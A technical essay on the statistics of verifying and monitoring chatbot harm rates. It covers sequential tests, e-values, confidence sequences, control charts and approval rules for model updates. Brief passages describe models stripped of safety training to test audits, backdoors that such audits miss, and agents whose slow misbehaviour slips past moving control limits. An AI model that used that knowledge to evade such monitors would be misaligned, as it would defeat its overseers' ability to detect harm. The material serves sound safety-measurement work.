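Suppose the old rate is 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages and the company claims 5. Wald's test then needs about 124,000 messages on average if the claim is true and about 70,000 if the old rate still holds. A single test with similar error risks needs about 195,000 messages in either case. The averages for Wald's test ignore overshoot, which is how far the last observation carries the total past a limit.

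Wald's test eventually ends in the standard case, with both limits in place, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the test was never widely adopted in medicine partly because it might run forever when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Nobody can say in advance how large the sample may become, which makes it hard to budget for human graders.

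### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

An analyst who drops the lower limit from Wald's test can keep collecting data for as long as they like. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the test then becomes anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops.

These tests measure evidence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

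In the example, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the harm rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per 100,000 messages. Each harmless message multiplies the money by about 1.00005, and each harmful one halves it. If the old rate still holds, the average multiplier is 0.9999 × 1.00005 + 0.0001 × 0.5, which equals 1, so no strategy makes money on average. A large gain is therefore strong evidence against the old rate.

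The running total is an e-process. Formally, an e-process E is a non-negative sequence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis at any stopping time, which is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of a false positive at any time:

P(E ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α

The threshold for a 5 percent risk is $20. If more than one gambler in twenty could turn $1 into $20 in a fair game and then leave, the average gambler would leave with more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game.

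The threshold stays the same each time the analyst checks the data. The analyst can also report 1 ÷ E as a p-value that remains valid under continuous monitoring, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026).

### Testing a claim that harm has halved

Every 100,000 messages add 5 to the natural logarithm of the evidence, and every harmful output subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69. The threshold on this scale is ln 20, or about 3.0.

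| Messages | Harmful outputs | Log evidence | E-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 20 | Improvement confirmed |
| 100,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | Continue |
| 200,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 21.5 | Improvement confirmed |
| 200,000 | 14 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Continue |
| 200,000 | 20 | −3.9 | 0.02 | Continue |

If the claim is true, 100,000 messages contain 5 harmful outputs on average, so the evidence grows by an average of 5 − 5 × 0.69, or about 1.53. Reaching the threshold therefore takes roughly 195,000 messages on average. Half of all tests would finish within about 157,000 messages, but one in five would need more than 268,000.

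A result confirmed this way shows that the rate fell below 10, but not that it is 5, which is only the value the analyst bet on.

A poor choice of bet can hide a real improvement. If the rate has fallen to 8, the evidence shrinks by an average of 0.55 per 100,000 messages, and the test has only about a 40 percent chance of ever confirming the fall. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the first dollar between two bets, one on a rate of 5 and one on a rate of 8. The test remains valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. At worst, one bet has to reach $40 on its own, so confirming a true rate of 5 takes up to about 240,000 messages instead of 195,000. But the test will eventually detect a rate of 8, after an average of at most about 1.7 million messages.

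### When the baseline is an estimate

An auditor rarely knows the old rate exactly. Suppose the true rate was 8, the baseline sample happened to give 10, and the rate hasn't changed since. A test that treats 10 as exact then has a 40 percent chance of eventually confirming an improvement that never happened.

The auditor can correct for this by testing against a cautious lower bound for the baseline and dividing the 5 percent risk between the two steps. This allows a 2.5 percent chance that the true old rate lies below the bound and a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive in the sequential test, which raises the test's threshold from 20 to 40. The table shows how this affects the test if the new rate is 5.

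| Baseline sample | Harmful outputs found | Lower bound per 100,000 | New messages needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate known exactly | – | 10.0 | 195,000 |
| 10 million messages | 1,000 | 9.4 | 298,000 |
| 1 million messages | 100 | 8.1 | 526,000 |
| 100,000 messages | 10 | 4.8 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the lower bound is already below the new rate, so later data cannot make up for the small baseline sample. A company that plans to claim progress next year should therefore grade a large sample this year.

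With a concurrent holdback, the analyst doesn't need a baseline from the past. If both versions handle equal random shares of traffic and are equally safe, each harmful output is as likely to come from one as from the other. If the new version produces harmful outputs half as often, a third of them come from it. The gambler therefore multiplies the money by 4/3 when a harmful output comes from the old version and by 2/3 when it comes from the new one. Confirming the improvement takes about 53 harmful outputs, or roughly 350,000 messages from each version. The test stays valid if the harm rate changes with the news, as long as both groups of users experience the same changes.

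### Confidence sequences

A company usually wants to know how large an improvement is as well as whether there was one. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on that satisfies a stronger condition:

P(the true rate lies in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 95%

To build one, the analyst runs a separate e-process against every possible harm rate and keeps the rates whose e-process is still below 20. Write λ for the rate under test per 100,000 messages, t for the number of messages in units of 100,000, and k for the number of harmful outputs. An analyst who spreads the first dollar over many alternative rates, using a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, gets

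E(λ) = [bᵃ × Γ(a + k)] ÷ [Γ(a) × (b + t)^(a + k)] × e^(λt) ÷ λᵏ

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The table uses a = 2 and b = 0.2, which centres the bets on 10 per 100,000. The analyst must choose these values before seeing the data.

| Messages | Harmful outputs | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10 | 2.4–9.2 | 1.7–11.1 |
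| 500,000 | 25 | 3.2–7.4 | 2.5–8.7 |
| 2,000,000 | 100 | 4.1–6.1 | 3.5–6.8 |

The confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary interval, but it allows the three-verdict rule to work under continuous monitoring. With a known baseline of 10 and an improvement margin of 20 percent, the claim holds if the rate is 8 or less. After 500,000 messages, the ordinary interval is entirely below 8, but an analyst who has been checking every week can't rely on it. The confidence sequence still contains 8, so the claim is unresolved. By two million messages, the confidence sequence supports the claim.

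### Dependence and changing rates

Conversations with a chatbot are not independent draws from a fixed population. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops. Many standard guarantees fail under these conditions because they require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information.

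An e-process requires neither independence nor a constant rate. If the next message has probability p of being harmful, given everything that has happened so far, the average multiplier in the example is p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1.00005, which is at most 1 whenever p is at least 10 per 100,000. The risk of a false positive is therefore still at most 5 percent if the rate rises to 30 and falls back to 12, or depends on yesterday's conversations.

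However, the condition applies to each message, so an average of 10 per 100,000 is not enough. Suppose harmful outputs always come in pairs, because users who get one ask for another. The overall rate is still 10 per 100,000, but between pairs the chance that the next message is harmful is only 5 per 100,000. The risk of a false positive then rises from 5 to 22 percent. As with other clustering, drawing single messages at random from a large log mostly removes the problem. The analyst can also count affected users instead of messages.

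Slow swings in the rate cause more trouble. Suppose an unchanged system has always alternated between quiet months with a rate of 5 and bad months with a rate of 15. A test that starts in a quiet spell of 200,000 graded messages has a 67 percent chance of indicating an improvement before the spell ends. The calculation is correct, since the rate in those months was below 10, but the system is no better than before. A concurrent comparison avoids this mistake.

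### Errors that more data cannot fix

Sequential tests control errors from chance and from checking the data repeatedly. They do not correct for a less sensitive grader or a changed user mix. If either one halves the recorded rate, the evidence for an improvement will eventually pass any threshold as more data arrive, even if the model is no safer.

A positive result also covers only the period of the test. If the rate jumps to 15 the following week, the claim about the earlier period may still be right, but the system is now worse than it was at the start. If the same bet kept running, the log evidence would fall by about 5.4 per 100,000 messages. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence about the later safety of a system that people are still learning to attack. After confirming an improvement, the team should start watching for deterioration.

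The choice of what to grade also limits what a test can establish. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that lets auditors pick each new test case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like. It tests whether the system falls below a fixed standard on some sufficiently large group of requests, and can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Because the auditors deliberately look for hard cases, the results cannot show how often the system fails on average, so they cannot establish that an average harm rate fell.

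Zhou and colleagues run a second e-process to decide when the system has passed. Passing shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failing group. It is not evidence that no such group exists unless the strategy would eventually have found one.

### Many harms and many versions

E-values allow repeated looks at one hypothesis, but testing many hypotheses still requires a correction. Suppose a company tracks 13 categories of harm and wants to name each one that improved. With a Bonferroni correction, the e-value needed for each category rises from 20 to 260. If a category's rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per 100,000, confirming the drop takes about 363,000 messages on average instead of 195,000. The number of messages less than doubles, even though the threshold is 13 times higher, because the e-value grows exponentially when the bet is right.

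The company can also average the 13 e-values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average is a valid e-value without correction, even if the categories depend on each other. But a large average shows only that at least one category improved, without establishing which. For example, if one category has an e-value of 390 and the other twelve have 0.5 each, the average is about 30.

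Wang and Ramdas developed a method for naming several categories at once while limiting the expected share of false claims among those reported. With 13 categories and a 5 percent limit, the company may report the top category if its e-value is at least 260, the top two if both reach 130, or the top three if all reach 87. The method suits a table of results in which one error among many is tolerable. A company that wants to be 95 percent sure of making no false claim should use the Bonferroni correction instead.

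Each new version tested also adds another chance of a false positive. Since nobody knows how many versions there will be, the developer can give each one a smaller share of the total risk than the last. For example, if version j gets a risk of 5% × 6 ÷ (π²j²), the total never exceeds 5 percent, however many versions follow. The threshold is then 33 for the first version and about 3,300 for the tenth. At the tenth version's threshold, confirming a halving from a known baseline would take around 530,000 messages on average.

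A team may keep a disappointing test running for as long as it likes, but restarting the test by resetting the money to $1 after a bad month adds another 5 percent chance of a false positive. E-detectors, a changepoint method, allow repeated starts but provide a different kind of guarantee. For a claim about an update, the plan should set one starting date, and the report should account for every test the company began.

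### An audit for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test for any difference between two versions. An auditor gives the same prompts to the original and the current model and scores both answers between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two scores will differ. Each new pair multiplies the money by

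S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) ÷ e^ε

where b and b′ are the old and new scores, φ is the network's output, and ε is the difference the auditor will tolerate. If the two sets of scores differ by no more than ε, on a measure of distance built from the same kind of network, S averages at most 1.

The researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by training them on unsafe answers, and saved ten altered versions of each. In 48 runs per version with up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions.

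The researchers also compared each model with itself, using different random seeds. The test gave one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two models. An ordinary test repeated after every batch gave two each for Llama and Gemma. These counts are weak evidence because there were so few runs. Even no false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent. The mathematical proof is a stronger reason to trust the limit on false alarms.

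A positive result shows that the model changed, but not whether it became better or worse. In one experiment, the test compared Llama's translations with those of Aya, a model built for many languages. It detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples, and the difference was a large improvement.

An auditor can turn the method into a test for improvement by betting in one direction only. After each pair of scores, the auditor multiplies the money by 1 + c × (b − b′), where b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's score, and c is between 0 and 1. The auditor must choose c before seeing the pair. This bet makes money on average only if the new model's scores are lower.

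Whether small samples are enough depends on the kind of behaviour. Richter and colleagues used prompts that often draw out toxic text, and even slight changes in the scores are informative. For a harm that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, 2,000 ordinary prompts would produce 0.2 cases on average. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to particular inputs.

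### Tracking a deployed model's risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for deterioration. They calculate an upper bound for the model's error rate before deployment and a confidence sequence for its error rate in use. They raise a warning when the lower end of the sequence exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, and they divide the permitted risk of a false alarm between the two bounds. This is the method used above for an estimated baseline, applied in the opposite direction.

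The tolerance prevents alarms about harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits within the picture consistently raised an alarm, although people can read shifted digits easily. They also tested photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the densest fog consistently raised an alarm.

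To test for improvement, an analyst swaps the bounds and checks whether the upper end of the new sequence is below the old lower bound by the required margin. It is not evidence of improvement if the original test raises no alarm, because the error rate may have stayed the same or risen by less than the tolerance.

The choice of bound also matters for rare harms. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but does not account for the small variance of rare events, so using it to estimate a harm rate to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 600 million messages. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance.

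When the error rate drifts, their method tracks the average rate since deployment began. This avoids assuming a constant rate, but a long good record can hide a recent rise in errors. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 percent of its first 9,000 cases and in 20 percent after that. If the tolerance is a rise of 5 percentage points, the running average takes another 9,000 cases to reach 15 percent, even with no sampling error.

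The method needs correct labels for at least some of the new cases, as noted in the documentation of MAPIE, a software library that implements it. A later extension by Zhang and colleagues needs fewer human labels, and another, presented in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, covers models that keep adapting during use. Like the original method, both look for deterioration.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests for any change in the data that it cannot adjust for. Its example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young patients arrive, *WATCH* reweights earlier cases to match the new ages and raises no alarm. If a new microbe makes the disease more severe in children, the link between age and risk changes, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

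WATCH ranks each new prediction error among earlier errors, using weights that correct for some shifts in the data. If nothing else has changed, the weighted ranks are spread evenly, and nobody can make money on average by betting on them. A second test uses only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the second does not, the likely cause is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

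On three public datasets (medical spending, bicycle rental and superconductors), WATCH detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 observations on average. The method by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803, with the same 1 percent limit on false alarms and its tolerance set to zero. The comparison is only roughly like for like, because WATCH responds to any change in the pattern of errors, while the other method raises an alarm only once the error rate has clearly risen.

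A test that reacts to any change can raise an alarm even when the change is an improvement. In the medical spending data, the researchers created a shift that made predictions more reliable, and the standard version of this kind of test, without the reweighting, still raised an alarm. WATCH avoided that alarm by adapting to the shift. But neither an alarm nor its absence can show that a system became safer.

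The first four versions of the paper also stated its main theorem without a necessary condition. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the condition, which is that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that the experiments and practical claims are unaffected because the case they test satisfies the condition. Anyone who adapts the method to chatbot conversations, where order often matters, would have to check whether the condition holds.

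### What it costs to look at any time

The table compares three ways of testing for a fall from a known rate of 10 per 100,000 to 5. Each has at most a 5 percent risk of a false positive.

| Design | When the analyst may stop | Largest sample | Average sample if the rate is 5 | Chance of confirming a rate of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | After 195,000 messages | 195,000 | 195,000 | 81% |
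| Group-sequential test | After 100,000 or 200,000 | 200,000 | 174,000 | 80% |
| E-process with a limit of 268,000 messages | After any message | 268,000 | 165,000 | 81% |

The single test confirms the improvement if reviewers find at most 12 harmful outputs. The group-sequential test confirms it if they find at most 3 at the first look or 12 in total at the second.

The e-process needs a message budget about 37 percent larger than the single test's, but when the claim is true it uses about 15 percent fewer messages on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a different problem. Compared with a fixed test, anytime-valid tests needed a larger sample in the worst case but a sample no larger on average.

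Group-sequential designs add very little to the maximum sample size. In simulated product experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that one extra look at the data with O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519.

The e-process uses the most messages when the claim is false. If the rate is still 10, it usually runs to its limit and uses about 263,000 messages on average, against 195,000 for the single test. The analyst can reduce this number by giving up when the claim looks very unlikely to be confirmed. Giving up early never raises the risk of a false positive, but it can miss a real improvement.

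A group-sequential test is usually the better choice for a report that appears every six months with one interim check. An e-process is worth the larger sample it needs when staff watch the results continuously or when nobody knows in advance how long the test will run.

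## Control charts for watching between updates

A sequential test ends once it has settled a claim, but people go on using the chatbot. Between updates, its developer needs a method that can run for years and show when the harm rate changes, such as a control chart. Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer, devised the first control chart at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s to help manufacturers keep their products uniform.

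Shewhart distinguished common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which comes from something outside the process, such as a filter that has stopped working. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with signatures. Five signatures by the same person differ slightly, and a sixth, a forgery, looks plainly different. To make the five more alike, the writer would have to change how they sign every time, and singling out the worst of the five would achieve nothing.

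### The Shewhart chart

Suppose reviewers grade a million messages a week and find 100 harmful outputs on average. For rare events, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its average, here 10. The analyst draws a centre line at 100 and control limits three standard deviations away, at 70 and 130. Each week the analyst plots the new count and investigates any point outside the limits.

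The average run length is the expected number of points before a chart signals. On stable, normally distributed data, a point falls outside three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is 1 ÷ 0.0027, or about 370 points. That is about seven years of weekly points or one year of daily ones. A false alarm can come much sooner, and a weekly chart has a 13 percent chance of at least one in its first year. A company that keeps separate daily charts for 13 kinds of harm should expect a false alarm about every four weeks.

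These figures assume that the counts vary only through sampling error. But weekly rates also change while the model stays the same, as Williams and colleagues found for ChatGPT. If such changes add another standard deviation of 10, the total standard deviation is about 14, and limits at 70 and 130 give a false alarm about once in 30 weeks. The analyst should therefore set the limits from the variation observed in a stable period, even though wider limits make real changes harder to detect.

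Control limits also discourage staff from reacting to every bad week. W. Edwards Deming called needless adjustment of a stable process "tampering", because it makes the results more variable. If a team adjusted a setting each week to fully offset the previous week's random deviation, the standard deviation of the results would rise by about 41 percent.

### Charts that remember earlier weeks

A Shewhart chart treats each point separately, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. Two other charts combine each new count with earlier ones. In the formulas below, x is the new count, μ the baseline average and σ the standard deviation.

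The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, starts at μ and moves part of the way towards each new count:

new average = λ × x + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ at 0.2, the latest week gets a fifth of the weight, and the weight of every earlier week shrinks by a fifth with each new week. After the first few weeks, the limits are μ ± Lσ × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)). With L at 2.938, the limits in the example are about 90 and 110.

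A CUSUM adds up deviations from the baseline. The analyst first converts each count to y = (x − μ) ÷ σ and then updates two sums, which both start at zero:

upper sum = max(0, old upper sum + y − k)

lower sum = max(0, old lower sum − y − k)

The allowance k, measured in standard deviations, is usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect. Because of the allowance, the sums fall back to zero after small random deviations, but a lasting shift makes one of them climb. The chart signals when either sum passes a threshold h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

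In the table, the true average rises from 100 to 110 in week 3.

| Week | Harmful outputs | EWMA | Upper CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 102.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 108 | 103.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 115 | 105.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 106 | 105.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 118 | 108.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 111 | 108.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 109 | 108.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 116 | 110.3 (alarm) | 5.5 (alarm) |

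No count comes near the Shewhart limit of 130, but both other charts signal in week 10. The average count since the CUSUM was last zero is 112, slightly above the true average of 110. Estimates made after an alarm tend to exaggerate the change, because an alarm is most likely when chance adds to the change.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives average run lengths for all three charts. One standard deviation corresponds to a 10 percent change in the example.

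| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA detect a 10 percent change about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and give fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects sudden large changes slightly faster, so analysts often run it alongside a CUSUM. But the ranking varies with the setting. In simulations of whether doctors followed guidelines on scans, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found that an EWMA gave significantly earlier feedback than the CUSUMs it tested.

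After an update or a repair, the analyst can give the CUSUM a head start by setting both sums to h ÷ 2 instead of zero. The chart then detects a shift of one standard deviation after 6.4 points on average instead of 10.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only slightly, from 465 points to 430. A head start makes sense for an AI model because new faults are most likely just after a change.

### Gaps between rare harms

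Counts work poorly when a harm is very rare. If reviewers find one case a week on average, the lower Shewhart limit is 1 − 3 × 1, or −2, and no weekly count can fall below that. Three-sigma limits can reveal an improvement only if the expected count is above 9.

A g chart plots the number of messages between consecutive harmful outputs. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* describes its use in anaesthesia, where each point is the number of cases between failures to follow a standard. Unlike a monthly percentage, this count does not reset at the end of each month. In one year of data, the g chart showed trends that were not visible on the monthly chart.

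If a harm occurs once per million messages on average, the chance of a gap between harms longer than n million messages is about e^(−n). A gap of more than 6.6 million messages therefore has a probability of 0.00135, the same as crossing one three-sigma limit. But a single gap is weak evidence of a modest change. If the rate halved, only 3.7 percent of gaps would be that long, and the first would appear after about 54 million messages on average.

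A CUSUM of the gaps between harmful outputs detects a change faster. To test for a doubling of the rate, the analyst adds ln 2 − g after each harmful output, where g is the latest gap divided by the baseline average gap, and resets any negative sum to zero. The average addition is 0.19 if the rate has doubled and −0.31 if it has not changed, in which case the sum stays near zero.

### Stability and improvement

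A year of points within the limits shows, at best, that a system has stayed about the same, though a developer may present it as evidence that the system is getting safer. A chatbot can be stable while producing 100 harmful outputs in every million graded messages. As Mohammed and colleagues argue, improving a stable process requires changing the process.

The table shows the chance that every weekly count stays between 70 and 130 for half a year, assuming the baseline of 100 is correct and only sampling error affects the counts.

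| Real change from the baseline | Chance that all 26 counts stay within the limits |
|---|---|
| 20% fall | 4% |
| 10% fall | 71% |
| No change | 94% |
| 10% rise | 48% |
| 20% rise | 1% |

If the measured harm rate stays within the control limits for half a year, that is strong evidence against a claim that the rate fell by 20 percent from the baseline. It is not enough to confirm or reject a claim that the rate fell by 10 percent, and the rate could also have risen by 10 percent.

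The lower CUSUM can test for improvement. To support a claim of at least a 20 percent fall, the analyst sets μ at 80 instead of 100 and σ at √80, or 8.9. If the true average is exactly 80, a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks, a risk of about 5 percent a year. If the average has fallen to 71, the chart signals after about ten weeks. Unlike an e-process, a CUSUM keeps resetting to zero and will eventually give a false alarm. A downward signal in the tenth year is therefore much weaker evidence than one in the first, unless the developer also reports how long the chart has run.

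An inaccurate baseline can do more damage than a badly chosen threshold. Suppose an analyst estimates the average from 12 weeks of data and, through ordinary sampling error, gets 103 instead of the true 100. A lower CUSUM centred on 103 will signal an improvement in an unchanged system about every 110 weeks instead of every 930. The textbook chapter describes a way to widen the limits so that false alarms are as rare as intended in 90 percent of cases. In its example, which has a baseline of 100 observations, this raises L for the EWMA from 2.94 to 3.38.

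A favourable signal also needs an explanation. Mohammed and colleagues charted hospital data in which one heart surgery unit's death rate was above the upper limit in 1984–87 and below the lower limit in 1988–90. They note that the unit may have improved strikingly or may have started treating different patients.

### Adjusting for each user's risk

A risk-adjusted CUSUM adjusts for changes in patients or users case by case, whereas standardization reweights whole groups. Surgeons need such charts because, as Woodall points out, heart patients who differ widely in age and health do not have the same chance of surviving an operation. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) add that rare adverse events call for cumulative monitoring rather than an annual review.

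For each exchange, the analyst uses what was known before the reply to estimate p, the chance that the baseline system would have given a harmful one. The analyst also chooses R, the change in the odds to test for, such as 0.5 for a halving. The score is:

- ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)) if the reply was harmless
- ln(R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)) if it was harmful

The analyst adds each score to the running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

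Suppose one user is in a mental health crisis, where the expected risk of a harmful reply is 0.02, and another wants help with a spreadsheet, where it is 0.0005. A harmless reply to the user in crisis adds 0.010 to the evidence that the odds of harm have halved. A harmless reply to the spreadsheet user adds only 0.00025, because the old system would almost certainly have given one too. A harmful reply to the user in crisis subtracts 0.683, which cancels the evidence from 68 harmless replies to similar users or about 2,700 to spreadsheet users.

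If the share of exchanges with users in crisis drops from 10 to 5 percent, the expected number of harmful replies per 100,000 exchanges falls from 245 to 148. An unadjusted chart would soon signal a 40 percent improvement. The average risk-adjusted score is negative before and after the change, so the adjusted sum stays near zero.

If the user mix is the original one and the odds have truly halved, the sum rises by about 37 per 100,000 exchanges. A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h exchanges before a false alarm, provided that the expected risks are right. With a threshold of 16.2, that average is more than 10 million exchanges, and the sum would cross the threshold and confirm the halving after about 43,000 exchanges.

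The expected risks serve as the chart's baseline. If a company re-estimates them every month from recent conversations, they will rise as the model gets worse, and the chart will compare the model with its own recent failures. The company should keep using the original estimates and report any revised ones separately.

### Bristol and Shipman

Control charts might have revealed two British medical scandals earlier. Too many babies died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998.

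Mohammed and colleagues plotted deaths among children under one year old after open-heart surgery. They write that control charts could have provided a basis for action at Bristol in 1987, but on their own chart Bristol was within the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and exceeded the upper limit only in the last period, from 1991 to March 1995. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues found that a sequential test could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. Outside action at Bristol began in 1998.

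Mohammed and colleagues charted deaths among Shipman's female patients aged 65 and over. His death rate was outside the control limits in 1993 and in every year from 1995 to 1998. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that their test could have flagged him in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with.

Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) acknowledge in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that even the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had the necessary data on family doctors' death rates at the time. They also report a trial of CUSUMs on 1,009 doctors for 1993–99, which adjusted for unexplained differences between doctors' patients. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. If doctors like these eleven were equally common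 among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, about 290 would have faced questions over deaths with an innocent explanation.

These studies are encouraging but weak evidence that charts would catch a problem before anyone suspected it, since the analysts already knew whom to look for. They also show why an alarm should start an investigation rather than decide its outcome. Mohammed and colleagues advise checking how staff collected the data, then the mix of patients, and only then the facilities and quality of care. For a chatbot, that means checking the sample and the grader, then the users, then the model and its safeguards. If the harm looks serious, the company can suspend the affected feature or switch to an older version during the investigation, two of the responses that Xie suggests.

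### Resetting the baseline after each update

Resetting the centre line after every update can hide a rise in the harm rate that builds up over several versions. A company might still reset it, using the new version's first few weeks, because that version may have a different normal harm rate. Suppose the company accepts any update that is no more than 10 percent worse than the version it replaces. Starting from 100 harmful outputs a week, six such updates can take the average to 110, 121, 133, 146, 161 and then 177, a 77 percent rise even though every update passed its test.

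Frequent resets can also keep the CUSUM from detecting an increase. A company that releases an update every six weeks and resets the sum to zero each time will usually miss a 10 percent rise, because such a rise takes the upper sum to only about 3.5 on average in six weeks.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under a plan agreed in advance, without a new review each time. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than 5 percentage points.

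In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two consecutive updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model across 50 runs.

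| Rule for approving an update | Proposals that slowly decline | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the latest one allowed the decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented the decline but allowed later gains to be lost, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems and limited the number of wrong approvals across the whole series of tests. However, when every proposal was a large improvement, this rule slowed approvals, which lowered the average sensitivity over the whole period by 1 to 2 points compared with the latest-version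 rule.

These results hold for a stable population of patients. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that different models were better at different times, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such protections control errors only if the data's distribution stays the same. The distribution of chatbot traffic changes, so a company that wants to use the rule should test all versions on the same requests, for example by replaying them.

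### Fixed and moving limits

Between updates, a company can leave the limits fixed or recalculate them from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another as facts changed. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms about legitimate learning. Recalculated limits avoided those alarms but missed an agent that went bad slowly enough.

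A lasting change gradually shifts a moving baseline, and the new rate looks normal once all the baseline data come from after the change. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same problem, because a slow enough decline never exceeds the allowance k. With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM adds up legitimate changes and raises false alarms. Helm and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, slow enough misbehaviour can escape moving limits, and they conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

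Suppose the average harm count starts at 100 a week and rises by 0.5 percent every week. After a year it is 30 percent higher. A moving baseline from the previous 12 weeks rises almost as fast, so the latest count is typically about 3 percent above it. A Shewhart chart with this baseline would signal about once in three years, hardly more often than if the average were constant. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 100 would usually signal within six months.

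A company should keep a chart with a fixed reference beside the one with a moving reference. The moving-reference chart helps catch sudden faults, such as a broken filter, even after users' habits have changed. The fixed-reference chart shows whether small changes have added up. If only the fixed-reference chart signals, the cause may be slow deterioration or a harmless change in what people ask. Risk adjustment and replays of a frozen set of old conversations help distinguish the two.

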